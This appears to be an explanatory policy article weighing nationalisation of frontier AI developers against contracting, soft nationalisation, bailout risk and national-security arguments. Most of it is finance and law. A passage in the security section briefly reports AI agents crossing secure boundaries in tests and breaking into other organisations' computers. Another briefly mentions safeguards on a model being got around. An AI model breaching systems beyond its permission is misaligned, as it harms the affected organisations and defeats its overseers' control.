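# Nationalising frontier AI developers or contracting with them: financial rescue, national security and public oversight

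## What is the choice between nationalising an AI developer and contracting with it?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all privately owned. A government that wants a say over what such a company builds has two broad options. It can nationalise the developer by taking ownership of all of it or a controlling share, with or without payment. Or it can leave the company with its private owners and buy from it on negotiated terms, as governments do with arms makers. Most American proposals fall between the two.

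According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in March 2026 that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities in all areas) were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. By June, President Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both supported some form of partial government ownership, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

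### What a developer has, and why governments care

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent most of it, $8.95 billion, on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). The company has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. A New York Times tally put its agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some are conditional. A state that acquired the whole company would also take on those commitments.

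All this spending produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model, and a thief can copy them like any other file. A developer also holds training data, software and a record of which experiments worked.

A government can seize data centres and model weights, but it cannot seize what staff know or make them work hard. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer to describe an industry with no settled method, where a handful of researchers can make the difference between leading and trailing. Californian law does not enforce non-compete agreements, so these researchers can leave whenever they like. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still did not regain a place among the leaders. This argument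 may come to matter less than jhallard's caveat that developers are automating their own research. The more they succeed, the less a takeover would depend on keeping the staff happy.

Governments care about AI developers mainly because of what their models can do, but also because the models could be stolen. Anthropic has kept its Mythos model from general release because the model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, cites press reports from early that month that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A RAND Corporation report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined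 foreign state without government help.

Some of the concern is about legitimacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) objects to private companies making decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that they will share the benefits broadly. Some of the concern is also financial. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national control over frontier AI, describes the developers as commercially fragile because they borrow far ahead of their earnings and depend on the market's continued confidence.

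### The range of arrangements

At one end of the range, the government is an **ordinary customer**. An agency buys access to a model on roughly the terms any large business would get, and can switch to another supplier if it dislikes them.

A **defence-style contractor** also stays in private ownership, but its staff hold security clearances, some of its work happens in secure facilities, and it negotiates what the government may do with its product. Those negotiations can fail, as they did between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. The Cairo Review predicts that American developers will end up in a similar position, plus mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

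**Mandatory testing or licensing** does not require the government to buy anything. A testing rule requires the developer to let the government examine a model, and a licensing rule also requires it to get permission before training or releasing one. The United States had neither as of November 2026. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) instead describes a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies screen models before release.

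With a **minority stake**, the government owns less than half of a company's shares, with or without votes and board seats. The US government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). Altman has reportedly suggested that it take 5% stakes in all the leading AI companies (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

A **golden share** is a different instrument, although people often confuse the two. It is a very small holding, sometimes a single share, that carries a veto over certain decisions under the company's rules. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares that would let governments step in when public safety is at risk. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* applies the name to partial equity stakes in general. This blurs an important distinction, because a true golden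 share gives its holder a say but almost no money, unlike a 5% stake without votes, which brings in only money.

In the remaining arrangements, the assets are publicly owned. At a **government-owned, contractor-operated** (GOCO) site, such as the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, the state owns the buildings and equipment and a private firm runs them under contract. For AI, the state might own the data centre and the weights and pay a developer to do the training. A **government corporation** does business-like work under its own statute. Kim's model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. An **agency** could also do the work itself, with public employees and money from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a version of this, a single national project under direct government control, and recommends giving it a board with legal authority to block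 the training of new models.

| Arrangement | Who owns | Who decides on release and use | Who bears losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Private investors | The developer, within the law | Investors |
| Defence-style contractor | Private investors | The developer for public release; the contract for government use | Investors, except for costs the contract reimburses |
| Mandatory testing or licensing | Private investors | The developer; a licensing authority can refuse | Investors |
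| Minority stake | Private investors and the state | Management, with whatever votes the state's shares carry | All shareholders, in proportion |
| Golden share | Private investors, almost entirely | Management, unless the state uses its veto | Investors |
| GOCO site | The state | The state sets the work; the contractor runs it day to day | The state; the contractor risks its fee |
| Government corporation | The state | A board, within its statute | The corporation, and behind it usually the state |
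| Agency | The state | Officials, under the president and the law | Taxpayers |

The last column gives only the formal position. A government that cannot do without a company may rescue it regardless of the contract or who owns the shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, therefore calls for any public stake to come with an explicit rule against automatic rescue. Such a rule may not be credible in a crisis.

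### Ownership, control and disclosure

Ownership, control and disclosure duties are separate, though the debate tends to treat them as one thing. Ownership determines who holds the shares or assets, and so who gains and loses. Control is the power to decide whether a model is released, to whom and for what. Disclosure duties determine what the company must reveal, and whether to a regulator, to investors or to the public.

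A government can control an AI developer's release, at least for a while, without owning shares in the company or telling the public much. By June 2026, the US government had directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. It had not bought any shares in Anthropic. The Cairo Review reports that officials offered no evidence or specifics, and that Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions.

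Then in October the company publicly filed a prospectus to sell shares on the stock market. The prospectus disclosed its revenue and losses, and also that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express noted. This disclosure resulted from securities law and gave the government neither a stake in the company nor a veto. When Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, the share sale was still waiting for the registration to take effect.

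Ownership could also change without changing who controls the company or what it must disclose. For example, a public fund could take 5% of Anthropic in non-voting shares, along the lines Kalash sets out. Taxpayers would share in the profits and losses, but the same managers would decide on releases and the company would not have to give the public any more information.

R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, would dispute this last case. It argues that a minority holding of any size is a powerful means of control when combined with political influence over business decisions. That may well be right, but the argument seems to rest mainly on the influence, and the Fable 5 restriction suggests that a government can have plenty of that without owning shares. Kalash has the opposite worry, that a state which is shareholder, customer and regulator at once will go easy on the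 company. He proposes keeping the shares in a separate fund, away from the ministries that buy or regulate AI, and capping or suspending their voting rights. So a passive stake is possible, but only if the government designs it that way and then leaves it alone.

States have often settled for controlling a technology without owning it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments seek authority over a technology's strategic uses, not ownership of the underlying science. It cites the internet, where the US government runs its own classified networks and leaves the commercial one to business. China's government could take over a developer far more easily than the American one could, but The Cairo Review argues that it has less reason to, because it already steers private companies through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power.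 A formal takeover might also drive away the researchers who made the company valuable.

### Soft nationalisation

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), written for the AI policy research group Convergence Analysis, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke based their argument on this gap between control and ownership. They were responding to a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government would gather frontier AI into a new Manhattan Project. They agreed that the government would want much more control, because private American companies led the field, advanced AI would affect the balance of power between states, and American governments put great weight on staying ahead. But they argued that a full takeover would be slow and expensive, would meet fierce legal resistance, and might destroy the competition that had produced the lead. Some developers are also deeply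 integrated into companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

So they expected the government to take the control it needed piece by piece. They listed thirteen groups of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. Officials might begin with reporting rules or a permanent liaison inside the company, then require approval for large training runs or clearances for key researchers, and in an extreme case appoint directors or buy the company outright. They call this build-up of state control over a company that stays privately owned "soft nationalisation". They offered it as a forecast and did not recommend any of the levers.

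The forecast rests on an assumption about how frightened the government is. If officials believed that a company was close to building something that could decide a war or escape human control, compensation and lawsuits might seem like small obstacles, and Cheng and Katzke allow for a full takeover as a last resort. The name is also a little too broad, since drug companies need permission to sell their products and are not called half-nationalised. It describes several levers used together better than any single one.

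An essay in the Cairo Review describes three stages of growing government control over AI developers that would come before nationalisation. The first is visibility, in which the government learns what developers are doing through reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which it gains a say over some deployments, who may use risky capabilities and the release of model weights. In the third, operational integration, developers do classified work, come to depend on defence and intelligence contracts, and receive chips and power according to government priorities. Nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. The essay names four things that could speed up the process: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn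 of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Events up to late 2026 fit the general direction but not the sequence. Visibility was still incomplete, since an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary 30-day channel for testing models before release. Yet the government had already restricted access to Fable 5, which belongs to the second stage, and Anthropic had engineers working inside the NSA, which looks like the third. The Cairo Review suggests that control will probably grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, in which case the order in which the government gains powers would depend on which crises happen first.

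### The case for ownership, and two ways of looking in

If a government can control an AI developer without owning it, nationalisation needs a further justification. One argument is financial. A developer may be too big to fail, meaning that its collapse would do so much damage that the government would have to rescue it. Since the public would already be insuring the developer, it might as well own it. The other argument is that AI is too dangerous or too strategically important for private hands. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs.

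Either way, the public needs a way to find out what happens inside the developer. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions, but it covers a private company's records only if an agency has obtained and controls them. Congressional committees can summon executives and demand documents from both agencies and companies, but only Congress can start this oversight.

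## Are the leading AI developers too big to fail?

The financial case for public ownership assumes that the government could not let a leading developer collapse. Whether that is true depends on who would lose money or a service they rely on, and whether those losses would cause others to fail.

### How a failure could spread

A developer's biggest obligations are promises to buy computing power. OpenAI planned to spend around $750 billion on it through 2030, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI's seven-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns* (2026). Spread over five years, that is about $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's current annual revenue of about $50 billion. By early November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,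 but has pared gains since* (2026).

If Anthropic stopped paying its suppliers, they would be left with chips and data centres that nobody was renting. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom among these suppliers, along with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Google could absorb such a loss, but a small cloud company that had borrowed heavily to build for one or two customers might not be able to. Its lenders would then lose money too.

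Suppliers, rather than developers, owe much of the debt behind the AI boom. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank expected the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

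Off-balance-sheet commitments often involve a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, that borrows money to build a data centre. The technology company signs a long lease or guarantees the debt, and the lenders rely on that promise. The debt does not appear among the technology company's own borrowings, so outsiders struggle to tell how much it would owe if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

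Financing is circular when suppliers invest in a customer that spends the money on their products. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of them in a private placement. Google also held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so if Anthropic failed, Google would lose that investment and a large customer at the same time. Nvidia has backed the obligations of other companies in the supply chain, raising worries about a "Bank of Nvidia", according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

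The damage can spread faster through falling share prices than through unpaid bills. On 4 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter. South Korea's main share index had risen that morning but closed down 5%. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI, each lost more than 6%. Shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell by as much as 10%, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. OpenAI had not missed a payment. But investors were already nervous after a turbulent November, so these falls probably overstate how much depends on OpenAI alone.

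In July, the Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could take as much as 2.2 percentage points off British GDP (LBC, *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*, 2026). Markets later had a partial test, when companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November. The Bank found only limited spillovers into other markets.

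A failure would also hurt customers. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. About 250 customers brought in $10 million or more. Some customers have built software and working routines around Anthropic's models, which they could not replace quickly.

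### The company, the sector and the service

"Too big to fail" can mean that the economy depends on one company, on the AI sector as a whole, or on the service customers use. Each claim needs different evidence and calls for a different response.

The claim that a single company is too big to fail is the hardest to establish. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The company says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet (NDTV Profit, *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*). That would cover more than two years of losses at the current rate if OpenAI could spend all of it, though its computing bills are due to grow. If OpenAI failed, the damage to its suppliers would depend on whether anyone else wanted its computing power. Rivals short of capacity might take over its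 leases, in which case suppliers would lose little.

If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, nobody would want the leases. That would be a crisis of the whole sector, and the Bank of England's evidence for this danger is much stronger. But that evidence mainly supports making banks and markets resilient. Buying OpenAI would not make customers pay more for AI, so it would do little for a data-centre owner whose other tenants were also in trouble. The Bank does not seem to have thought a crisis was imminent. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, on the day it published the warning, the Bank also set out plans to lower capital requirements for some British lenders.

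A service is too important to fail if customers cannot do without it and cannot replace it in time. A bank that has tested one model for months before letting it handle transactions cannot switch as quickly as someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails. Recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank of England to warn financial institutions against relying on a single provider of critical software. If the service is what matters, the government needs to keep it running long enough for customers to move or for a new owner to take over, which it can do without saving the shareholders.

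### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She said a government guarantee, or "backstop", could lower the cost of borrowing. It would also raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a project that OpenAI could pay for with debt, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025).

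Friar withdrew the remark that night. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her use of the word had muddied the point, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Wheeler (2025) compares the two statements in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*. Friar had first spoken of a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen", but in the correction she wrote that building industrial capacity required both the private sector and government to play their part. The new wording was vague enough to cover almost any kind of support, including a guarantee.

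David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Other officials said the government had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Altman also rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres and wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States, but he considered that a separate matter.

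Some Democrats in Congress wanted to rule out a bailout in advance. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told a House hearing on 18 November that Congress should not consider one if the AI bubble burst. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to Altman asking for an assurance that OpenAI would not seek a bailout.

Sacks himself soon gave a reason to doubt the White House's promise. On 24 November he posted that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, that a reversal would risk a recession, and that the country must not go backwards. He did not propose a bailout, but a government that believes this will find it hard to let a leading developer collapse.

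By June 2026, senior officials were discussing a different arrangement with developers, in which the companies would voluntarily cede shares to the government. A Reuters column on the talks noted that some people might see such a stake as a sign that a company was too big to fail. The government could therefore create the expectation of a rescue while refusing to guarantee any debts. As of early December 2026, it had announced no guarantee for OpenAI.

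Lenders sometimes assume a government guarantee even when the government denies it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages, told investors that the US government did not guarantee their bonds. Investors still lent to them at low interest rates because they expected a rescue, and the government rescued both companies in 2008.

### What a guarantee does to incentives

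Moral hazard is the incentive to take larger risks when someone else will bear the losses. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and its owners borrow the whole amount at no interest. It is equally likely to return 160 or 20. The average return is 90, which is 10 less than the cost.

Without a guarantee, no lender will fund the project. Lenders who ask only for their 100 back will get 100 half the time and 20 the other half, or 60 on average. To break even, they would have to be repaid 180 when the project succeeds, because the average of 180 and 20 is 100, but the project never returns more than 160.

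Now suppose the government guarantees the loan. Lenders get their 100 back either way, so they are willing to lend at no interest. The gains and losses are then as follows:

| | Project returns 160 | Project returns 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners | +60 | 0 | +30 |
| Taxpayers | 0 | −80 | −40 |
| Society as a whole | +60 | −80 | −10 |

The owners expect to gain 30 from a project that makes society poorer by 10. Requiring them to put in their own money deters them only if they put in enough. If they pay 50 of the 100 themselves, they stand to gain 60 or lose 50, and will still go ahead. They will decline only if their contribution exceeds 60. The higher loan-to-value ratio that Friar described would make the problem worse by letting owners contribute less.

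Public ownership would change who gets the gains but not the project's overall expected loss. If the state owned the whole data centre, taxpayers would collect the owners' gain of 30 as well as bearing the loss of 40, so they would still expect to lose 10. This is fairer to taxpayers than a free guarantee, but the project would be worth building only if it had benefits that its revenue leaves out. If its users gained more than 10 on average beyond what they paid, society would benefit overall despite the financial loss.

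### The proposal to nationalise failed developers

Schneier and Sanders (August 2026) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies' models do a lot of good even if they never earn a return for shareholders. They concluded that the government should take ownership of the companies if investors abandon them.

The proposal would split each company in two. Product innovation would go to a publicly managed organisation similar to a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Computing operations would become a utility like water or electricity, with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution and strict rules for balancing fees against the need to invest. The split has some logic, because nobody can price research results in advance, while running a finished model is a more routine service with measurable costs. Executives and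 investors would get no golden parachutes, and pay would be brought into line with the civil service.

Schneier and Sanders gave several reasons why investors might lose faith. Models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. The best ones behave similarly, which holds down prices, and competitors only a few months behind give theirs away.

So far, investors have not lost faith in Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% on the second quarter, and its operating loss was only $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months mostly reflects a non-cash accounting charge. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale on record, well ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares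 closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

OpenAI fits the description better. It has delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027 and is now trying to raise no more than $20 billion from private investors, down from $30 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It lowered the target because investors showed less interest than it had expected. But it still hopes for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and much of its recent trouble seems to come from a disappointing new model. So neither company meets the condition for nationalisation.

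Schneier and Sanders also do not say clearly what would trigger a takeover. A company can keep operating after its share price falls, as long as it has cash to pay its bills. If the government waited until the cash ran out, many of the researchers might already have left.

Their argument also weakens its own case for a rescue, because if the best models are nearly interchangeable and free ones are only months behind, most customers could replace a failed developer's service fairly quickly. They could reply that they want to save the research teams more than any particular model, but those teams would be hard to keep on civil-service pay while Google and Meta can fund AI research from their other profits.

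Cost is another difficulty. Schneier and Sanders point out that Congress already manages a $200 billion research and development portfolio. Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months alone equal about a third of that. A public laboratory could train fewer models, as they recommend, but it would first have to get out of the contracts, probably through bankruptcy.

### What the rescues of 2008 cost

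Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the leading AI developers and pay their owners nothing. Any other kind of takeover would require the government to decide how far to protect owners, lenders and suppliers. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government made very different choices for the insurer AIG, the carmaker General Motors, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

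| Company | Rescue terms | Private shareholders | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | An initial loan of up to $85 billion at a high interest rate, in return for a 79.9% stake; total support later reached about $182 billion | Kept a small part of the company | The government reported a gain of about $23 billion by the end of 2012 |
| General Motors | About $50 billion, a bankruptcy, and a stake of about 61% in the new company | Lost everything | A loss of about $11 billion |
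| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Government control, with money as needed in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares | Kept their shares, but lost control and later almost all claim on profits | $191 billion paid in and about $300 billion received by 2019 |

These figures, which make two of the three rescues look profitable, leave out the risk that taxpayers took. A private investor would have demanded a much higher return for that risk. In *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), the economist Deborah Lucas allowed for it and estimated the direct cost of the American crisis bailouts at about $500 billion.

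The companies the government rescued also had assets that it could afford to hold until prices recovered. AIG owned sound insurance businesses, General Motors had factories and brands, and the mortgages behind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would bring in money for decades. Holding an AI developer would be expensive, because its models go out of date within months and keeping up means paying for new ones.

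The rescues of AIG and General Motors also show that a government rescuing an AI developer would face a dilemma over whether to protect its suppliers from losses. The AIG rescue paid many of the company's trading partners, mostly large banks, in full. If the government honoured all of Anthropic's contracts in the same way, much of the money would go to Google, Amazon and other suppliers that took the risk knowingly. General Motors went through bankruptcy, which imposed losses on its bondholders and let it shed contracts. A developer could also use bankruptcy to cut its computing bills, but its suppliers would then take the losses that the rescue was meant to prevent.

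### Letting a developer fail

The case for letting developers fail is that bankruptcy can remove the owners without destroying the business. Lenders and suppliers who expect to bear losses also have a reason to be careful beforehand. Sacks's argument that other companies would replace a failed developer also supports letting developers fail.

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI companions, is a small example. The company was once worth more than $1 billion and faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running and that user data would move to the buyer, except for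 under-18s' data and accounts.

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company sell its assets quickly, usually free of old debts. General Motors used it, and so did Character.AI, whose sale took less than two months and kept the service running without public money. But 42 state attorneys general objected on privacy grounds to the sale of users' chats. This problem would be more serious at a developer whose business customers have shared source code and internal documents.

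It is doubtful whether this would work for OpenAI or Anthropic. Many investors can find $32 million, but very few could buy a frontier developer and pay for the computing power it needs. The most likely buyers are Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and a sale to one of them might raise competition concerns. The government would probably block many foreign buyers on security grounds, because the buyer would get the company's model weights.

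A frontier developer would also need billions of dollars to keep running while a court arranged the sale. Private lenders might not provide the money during a market panic. They didn't for General Motors, so the government became the main lender during its bankruptcy. Meanwhile, researchers could leave, and someone would still have to guard the weights and any unreleased models.

The government could lend to a bankrupt developer only for these purposes, to be repaid before older debts, and let shareholders and existing lenders take their losses. That would protect the service at a much lower cost than guaranteeing all of the company's commitments. Since the 2008 crisis, large American banks have had to file plans, known as living wills, for how they could fail without a bailout. This approach would work better if developers had similar plans, which could set out who would keep the models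 running, who would hold the weights, and which computing contracts the service needs.

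## Does national security require state ownership of frontier AI?

The security case for state ownership combines up to five claims: AI models have uses that resemble those of weapons; private companies cannot stop foreign states from stealing the models; no private person should hold the power the models will bring; the United States can stay ahead of China only if someone directs the work centrally; and only a government can slow development if it becomes too dangerous. Most advocates rely on two or three of these claims, and each could be true without the state having to own a company.

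### Who makes the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) contains the best-known version of the national security argument. He predicted that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, because AI far beyond human ability would determine who wins wars. He thought a start-up could not protect such AI from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. But he left the project's legal form open: developers might join more or less voluntarily, and their relationship with the state might resemble Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon. People cite the essay more often than any other as a prediction of nationalisation, but what it predicts could happen without the state taking ownership of any developer.

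Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants a change of ownership. In his October 2026 column, he cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also cites a draft bill Anthropic was promoting, under which regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is uncharitable, since a threshold for banning a model does not make smaller harms lawful. His better point is that outsiders cannot tell whether the industry's warnings are sincere or meant to raise the companies' value.

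When he republished the column in November, Ackerman said the issue was sovereignty, which the people must win against the oligarchs. He had made a related argument a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. If AI is as vital to national security as executives claim when they want government money, he wrote, it is too important for a few billionaires to control, and only the state has the power to take it from them. This is a good reply to executives seeking a bailout. But as a general rule, it would also require nationalising General Dynamics, a privately owned company that the United States depends on for nuclear submarines.

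Neither Alex Karp nor Sam Altman really argued for nationalisation, though both often appear in this debate as supporters of it. Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the military. In March 2026 he warned that an industry that took white-collar jobs and snubbed the military would end up nationalised, according to Futurism. By June he was saying that those who wanted to nationalise the developers had the momentum, as Lichtenberg reported. Karp was predicting a political outcome, and his warning suggests that companies could avoid a takeover by working with the military, which would suit Palantir. Altman qualified his March 2026 remark about a government project by adding that a close partnership between governments and developers was "super important", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

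### Bills that name nationalisation

Two US Senate proposals mention nationalisation. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the earlier one, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would have the Energy Department test advanced models and prepare options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control.

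The bill does not authorise a takeover. Its enforceable provisions cover anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer would have to give the department its code, training data and model weights on request. It could not release the system until it complied, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year.

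Senator Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, published a much broader discussion draft in March 2026 (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes the same kind of Energy Department programme but omits nationalisation, which the draft itself includes. The Cairo Review quotes the draft's phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which is the Hawley–Blumenthal wording. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that the draft would direct the department to study nationalising AI developers. Both proposals therefore ask for a study of nationalisation, while the power to demand model weights would take effect much sooner.

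### Models as weapons

The evidence for weapon-like uses is strongest in cybersecurity. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic conceded the main premise of the case for state control when it withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) adds that AI agents have crossed supposedly secure boundaries during tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Researchers have also used AI to design working viruses. These infect only bacteria, but similar methods could lower the skill needed to make something that harms people.

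Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because Nvidia's chips are used in video games and medical imaging, and he recommends them to his own family. This is a fair point about chips, but it only partly addresses the concern about models. A model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous even if most people use it to draft emails.

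The same model weights serve both dangerous and ordinary uses. For example, finding a software flaw is the first step in fixing it as well as in exploiting it. If the government took over a developer because of its models' most dangerous uses, it would also end up running a large general software business.

Governments often handle mixed uses of this kind by controlling access. Some of the American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens belong to universities and companies, but all must register with the government, which vets the staff who handle the pathogens. Even with nuclear arms, the American government owns the warheads and the main plants that make them, but Lockheed Martin builds the Trident missiles that carry some of them. The comparison with weapons supports government custody of particular models better than it supports ownership of the companies.

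### Protecting the weights

RAND's 2024 report on theft by foreign states, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five levels of security. A developer at the highest level could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but it could reach that level only with government help.

Government custody would not necessarily keep the weights safe. The Foundation for American Innovation points to the Energy Department's record, since the department could demand weights under both Senate proposals. Intruders breached its systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached the Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. A government project would presumably keep weights on classified systems, which are harder to reach than business networks.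 But the National Security Agency failed to protect its own hacking tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017.

Where the weights are kept probably matters more than who owns them. A company that serves millions of customers, whether private or state-owned, needs copies in many data centres. Locking the weights in one secure facility would mean giving up most of that business. If the government thinks a model is dangerous enough to justify this, it can require a private developer to do it, just as it requires arms makers to keep classified work in approved buildings.

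### Private power and state power

*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, objects that a handful of billionaires may determine humanity's future with "virtually no democratic input". Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund that would have voting rights and board seats. He says this would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

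David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, replied that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency that a central government AI would be worse, because it would control information and behaviour more completely. He imagined it rewriting history, carrying out mass surveillance of Americans and making benefits depend on approved conduct.

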